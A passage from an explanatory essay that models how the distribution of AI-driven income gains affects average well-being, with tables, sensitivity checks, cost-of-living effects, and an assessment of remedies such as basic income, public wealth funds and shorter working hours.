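about a fortieth as much as when everyone's income doubles. If everyone else's real income fell by a little under 2%, average well-being would not rise at all, although the country would be almost twice as rich.

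The table shows what happens between these extremes.

| Share of the gain going to the top 1% | Rise in the top 1%'s income | Rise in everyone else's income | Rise in average well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the same amount for every person) | 5% | 124% | 0.32 |
| 20% (everyone's income doubles) | 100% | 100% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 250% | 63% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 400% | 25% | 0.09 |
| 90% | 450% | 13% | 0.05 |
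| 100% | 500% | 0% | 0.007 |

The rise in average well-being shrinks slowly at first as the top 1% take more of the income gain. If they took half, average well-being would still rise about 70% as much as it would if everyone's income doubled. The rise is close to zero only if they take nearly everything. The first row probably understates the benefit of equal payments, because it treats everyone outside the top 1% as starting with the same income, and the same payment would do more for the poorest.

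### Which findings would change the result?

Replacing 0.4 with Layard and De Neve's lower figure of 0.3 would shrink every number in the last column by a quarter and leave the ratios unchanged. The starting share also matters little to the comparison. If the top 1% began with 10% of income instead of 20% and took the whole gain, the average would rise by 0.010 points instead of 0.007.

Some studies of millionaires suggest that well-being might rise faster among the very rich than the logarithm predicts. But even if 1% of people went from 7 to a perfect 10, the average would rise by only 0.03 points. If well-being instead levels off at around $200,000 a year, the average would rise by less than 0.007 points.

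Social comparison could turn the small gain into a loss. Suppose people compare their income with the national average, and other people's income matters 0.22 times as much as their own, as the Norwegian tax records roughly imply. Doubling the national average then lowers everyone's well-being by 0.22 × 0.277, or about 0.06 points. Shared growth would still raise average well-being by 0.22 points, but growth that went entirely to the top 1% would lower it by 0.05. The gap is 0.27 points, the same as without comparison, because the national average doubles either way. The loss would be smaller if people mostly compare themselves with colleagues and neighbours, as the evidence suggests, because few people have billionaires as colleagues or neighbours.

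The case for sharing AI wealth would be much weaker if people fully get used to higher incomes, because even shared growth would then add little to well-being in the long run. Sharing would still matter for the poor, since people don't seem to get used to poverty. The evidence from national trends can't rule out full adaptation to higher incomes.

The calculation also assumes that nobody loses a job. If unemployment lowers a person's well-being by about 0.44 points beyond the effect of the lost income, job losses among 1.6% of the population would cancel the gain of 0.007. It would take job losses among more than 60% to cancel the gain of 0.277.

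Finally, the calculation uses income, while the most striking figures on AI concern wealth. A founder whose shares rise by $10 billion can't spend most of that money until she sells the shares or borrows against them, and until then her gain doesn't leave fewer houses or holidays for anyone else. Wealth figures may therefore exaggerate how unequally people live, though a large shareholding can bring power immediately.

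### Could everyone gain, whoever owns the firms?

In the last row of the table, only the owners gain, which has rarely happened with new technology. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the total benefit of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest reached consumers through lower prices. If AI cut everyone's cost of living by 2%, average well-being would rise by about 0.008 points, more than it would if national income doubled and the top 1% received the whole increase.

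*Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026) describes an optimistic future in which competition makes AI a cheap product that everyone can use. Someone who can't afford a tutor, an accountant or a programmer could then get similar help for very little money. In an experiment Barr cites, professionals who used AI finished short writing tasks 40% faster, and their work was 18% better. Those who had done worst without AI improved the most.

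AI use also seems to be spreading beyond the best-paid jobs. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, analysed samples of about a million conversations with the AI model Claude. They estimate that AI saves working time worth about $2.7 trillion a year in 86 countries, or 3.4% of their combined GDP, with a plausible range of $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. The savings go disproportionately to well-paid occupations, especially in poor countries, but this imbalance shrank in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026. Part of the change may reflect the kind of people who use Claude. Employers may also keep the value of the time their workers save.

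Medicine could matter even more than lower prices. Average well-being scores leave out how long people live. Suppose a new drug extends someone's life from 80 years to 82, and she rates her life 7 out of 10 throughout. One way to measure the benefit is to multiply the two extra years by 7, which gives 14 points. Spread over 80 years, that is 0.175 points a year, more than half the benefit of doubling her income. This method assumes that a life rated 0 is no better or worse than not being alive. That is debatable, but the gain would still be large if the neutral point were set higher. She would benefit just as much if the drug made its inventor a billionaire, as long as she could afford it.

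Large fortunes can also pay for investment. Allen argued that high profits during the Engels pause financed the machines that later raised productivity and wages. Daco makes a similar point about the 1990s, when a few technology companies took the early gains before cheaper software spread through the economy and wages rose. He doesn't think AI is certain to follow the same timetable.

Rich people can also give their money away. If the top 1% took the whole gain and then gave a tenth of it to everyone else, average well-being would rise by 0.05 points instead of 0.007. Gifts to people in very poor countries would raise well-being far more per dollar. But the owners decide whether to give, so other people can't plan their lives around these gifts.

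Governments can require more sharing, but taxes may discourage work and investment. Suppose the top 1% would otherwise take half of the gains from a doubling of income, which would raise average well-being by 0.20 points. If everyone's income rose at the same rate, growth of 64% would raise average well-being by the same amount. Sharing the gains equally would therefore leave average well-being higher as long as it reduced total growth by less than about a third. If redistribution slowed growth by one percentage point a year, it would cancel this benefit in around 20 years. A moderate loss of growth would therefore be worth accepting, but a badly designed tax could do more harm than the inequality it reduced.

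The optimistic case is strongest for software, information and medicines, which firms can copy cheaply. It also depends on competition. Barr warns that a few firms could come to dominate AI because they have the most data and computing power and can use their own AI to develop better AI. So far competition has kept access fairly broad, according to IANS's *US* (2026), a news report on his November speech. If competition weakened, the leading firms could charge far more than their services cost to provide.

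### How people can lose when their pay doesn't fall

If newly rich people push up housing costs, a small rise could cancel the 0.007-point gain in the calculation. A 6% rise across the country would be enough, because it would take away about 1.8% of real income from households that spend 30% of their income on housing.

The number of newly rich people probably matters more for housing than the size of the largest fortunes. Osmonbekov's figures imply that the top 0.1% hold property worth about 7% of their wealth, compared with 14% for the rest of the top 1%. A founder who gains $10 billion may buy a few more houses, but if 10,000 employees gain $1 million each, many of them will bid for ordinary family homes in the same city.

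Data centres can raise electricity bills if they use more power than the local grid can cheaply supply. Lichtenberg reports a Politico poll in which the share of Americans who believed that data centres raise bills grew from 43% in January 2026 to nearly 60% in July. The poll measured beliefs rather than bills, which also depend on things like fuel prices and grid repairs. For a household that spends 3% of its income on electricity, the bill would have to rise by about 60% to take as much of its income as a 6% rise in housing costs. A pensioner who spends 10% of her income on electricity would lose the same share from an 18% rise.

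Even a pension that rises with average prices may not protect her. Suppose AI makes many services 15% cheaper, while housing and energy become 15% dearer. If the average household spends 40% of its budget on each group, the two changes cancel and the official price index stays flat, so her pension stays the same. But if she rents, and spends 60% of her budget on housing and energy and only 20% on the cheaper services, her own cost of living rises by

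0.6 × 15% − 0.2 × 15% = 6%.

She loses about 0.02 points on the worldwide curve, even though the index shows no inflation. A government could avoid this loss by linking pensions to the prices pensioners pay.

Workers may also lose bargaining power before they lose any pay. If software can do most of a clerk's job for $10 an hour, her employer has less reason to agree when she asks for a raise, a quieter office or Fridays off. She may put up with a bad manager because other firms have stopped hiring. A sense of control statistically accounts for much of the link between income and happiness, so she could become less happy on the same salary. But AI can also strengthen a worker's position. If it lets her do her own bookkeeping and programming, she may find it easier to leave and start a business.

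Concentrated wealth can affect politics too. *AI will make the 'tech bro' class even richer* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who warns that "economic inequality can be reinforced into political inequality". Stiglitz argues that some technology billionaires are pushing for smaller government just when workers may need more help to change jobs. Gioino also reports that President Trump indefinitely postponed an executive order on AI in May 2026 after several technology billionaires campaigned against it. Earlier evidence linked happiness to generous safety nets, so people could be worse off if the owners of AI firms used their influence to weaken them.

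However, local opposition blocked or delayed 75 data-centre projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, Lichtenberg reports, and New York State introduced a moratorium on large data centres in July. These cases suggest that voters can resist rich companies when the harms are local. It may be harder to organise against a gradual fall in corporate taxes or union membership.

Some well-being researchers worry about control over information as well. In February 2025, Barrington-Leigh, Beatton and colleagues asked a panel of experts whether AI had improved human well-being since 2000 (*Artificial intelligence and wellbeing*, 2025). Many neither agreed nor disagreed, often because they knew of little evidence. Kelsey O'Connor, who works on the Easterlin paradox, wrote that without oversight AI would concentrate economic and informational power in very few hands and so lower well-being.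 That is an informed guess, and the panel answered before most of AI's recent progress.

### What could each remedy supply?

Politicians and AI companies have proposed several ways to share the gains from AI. Musk predicts that AI will pay for a "universal high income", a more generous version of a basic income. In October 2025 Anthropic listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among possible responses to rapid economic change. That month Senator Bernie Sanders called for a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay. Barr mentions education, training, competition and tax policy, without endorsing particular measures.

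These proposals would supply different things.

| Remedy | Money | Time | Social ties | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Most valuable to the poor | Some, if people choose to work less | Only indirectly | Little by itself |
| Public wealth fund | Rises with company profits | Little, unless payments are large | Only indirectly | Little by itself |
| Shorter hours on the same pay | Nothing extra | Yes, often at the same time as others | More time for friends, while keeping colleagues | Keeps people in their jobs |
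| Training and help changing jobs | Through wages | None | Through new colleagues | Depends on the new job |

A basic income is the most direct way to share money. Paying $1,000 a month to about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, or about a tenth of today's economy. If AI doubled national income, that share would fall to about a twentieth. The three-year trials had mixed results, and they can't show what a permanent payment to everyone would do. Everyone would also depend on future governments to keep paying, which is risky if workers have lost the power to strike.

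A public wealth fund would buy shares for the whole population and use the returns to pay dividends or fund public services. Alaska has paid its residents dividends from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. Osmonbekov's and Beren's figures imply that American households own roughly $65 trillion of shares and mutual funds. If a public fund owned a tenth of that and paid out 4% a year, each of about 340 million Americans would receive around $760. For someone living on $20,000, that is worth

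0.4 × ln(20,760 / 20,000) ≈ 0.015 points

a year. This is a small gain, but it would grow if AI made the companies far more valuable. The fund would work like insurance, paying the most in the future where owners gain the most. To do so, it must buy its shares before they rise, and the government has to find the money now. A government that owned part of the AI firms might also be reluctant to regulate them strictly.

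Shorter hours would help people who have enough money but too little time. They could also let more people keep the colleagues, routine and role that come with a job. If a whole town has Friday off, friends are free together, whereas people who use a basic income to work less may take different days off. To produce as much in 32 hours as in 40, a worker has to produce 25% more per hour. AI may make that possible sooner in offices than in care homes. A legal limit on hours may help less than the voluntary four-day-week trials suggest.

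Supporters of shorter hours sometimes hope that cutting hours will also create jobs. Work that occupies 100 people for 40 hours each could occupy 125 people for 32 hours each. Barr points out that the economy doesn't contain a fixed amount of work, so those 25 extra jobs may not appear. Firms might buy more AI instead of hiring, particularly if they had to pay each new worker a full salary. Shorter hours also don't directly help pensioners, or unemployed people if no new jobs appear.

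Training can provide money, colleagues and purpose together, but only if it leads to a job. If AI keeps improving quickly, it may be able to do the new job before the worker has finished training. Competition policy instead makes AI services cheaper for everyone, which could benefit both pensioners and employees without any government payment.

The right mix depends on how AI changes the economy. If most people keep their jobs and AI mainly raises output, shorter hours and stronger competition may achieve much of what is needed. If profits replace wages on a large scale, people will need another source of income, which a fund or a tax on profits could supply. Stevenson argues that society should also give more recognition to people who care for relatives, teach, volunteer or organise local groups. A basic income might let an unemployed accountant coach a children's football team, but she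 would still need a team, a pitch and parents who welcome her.
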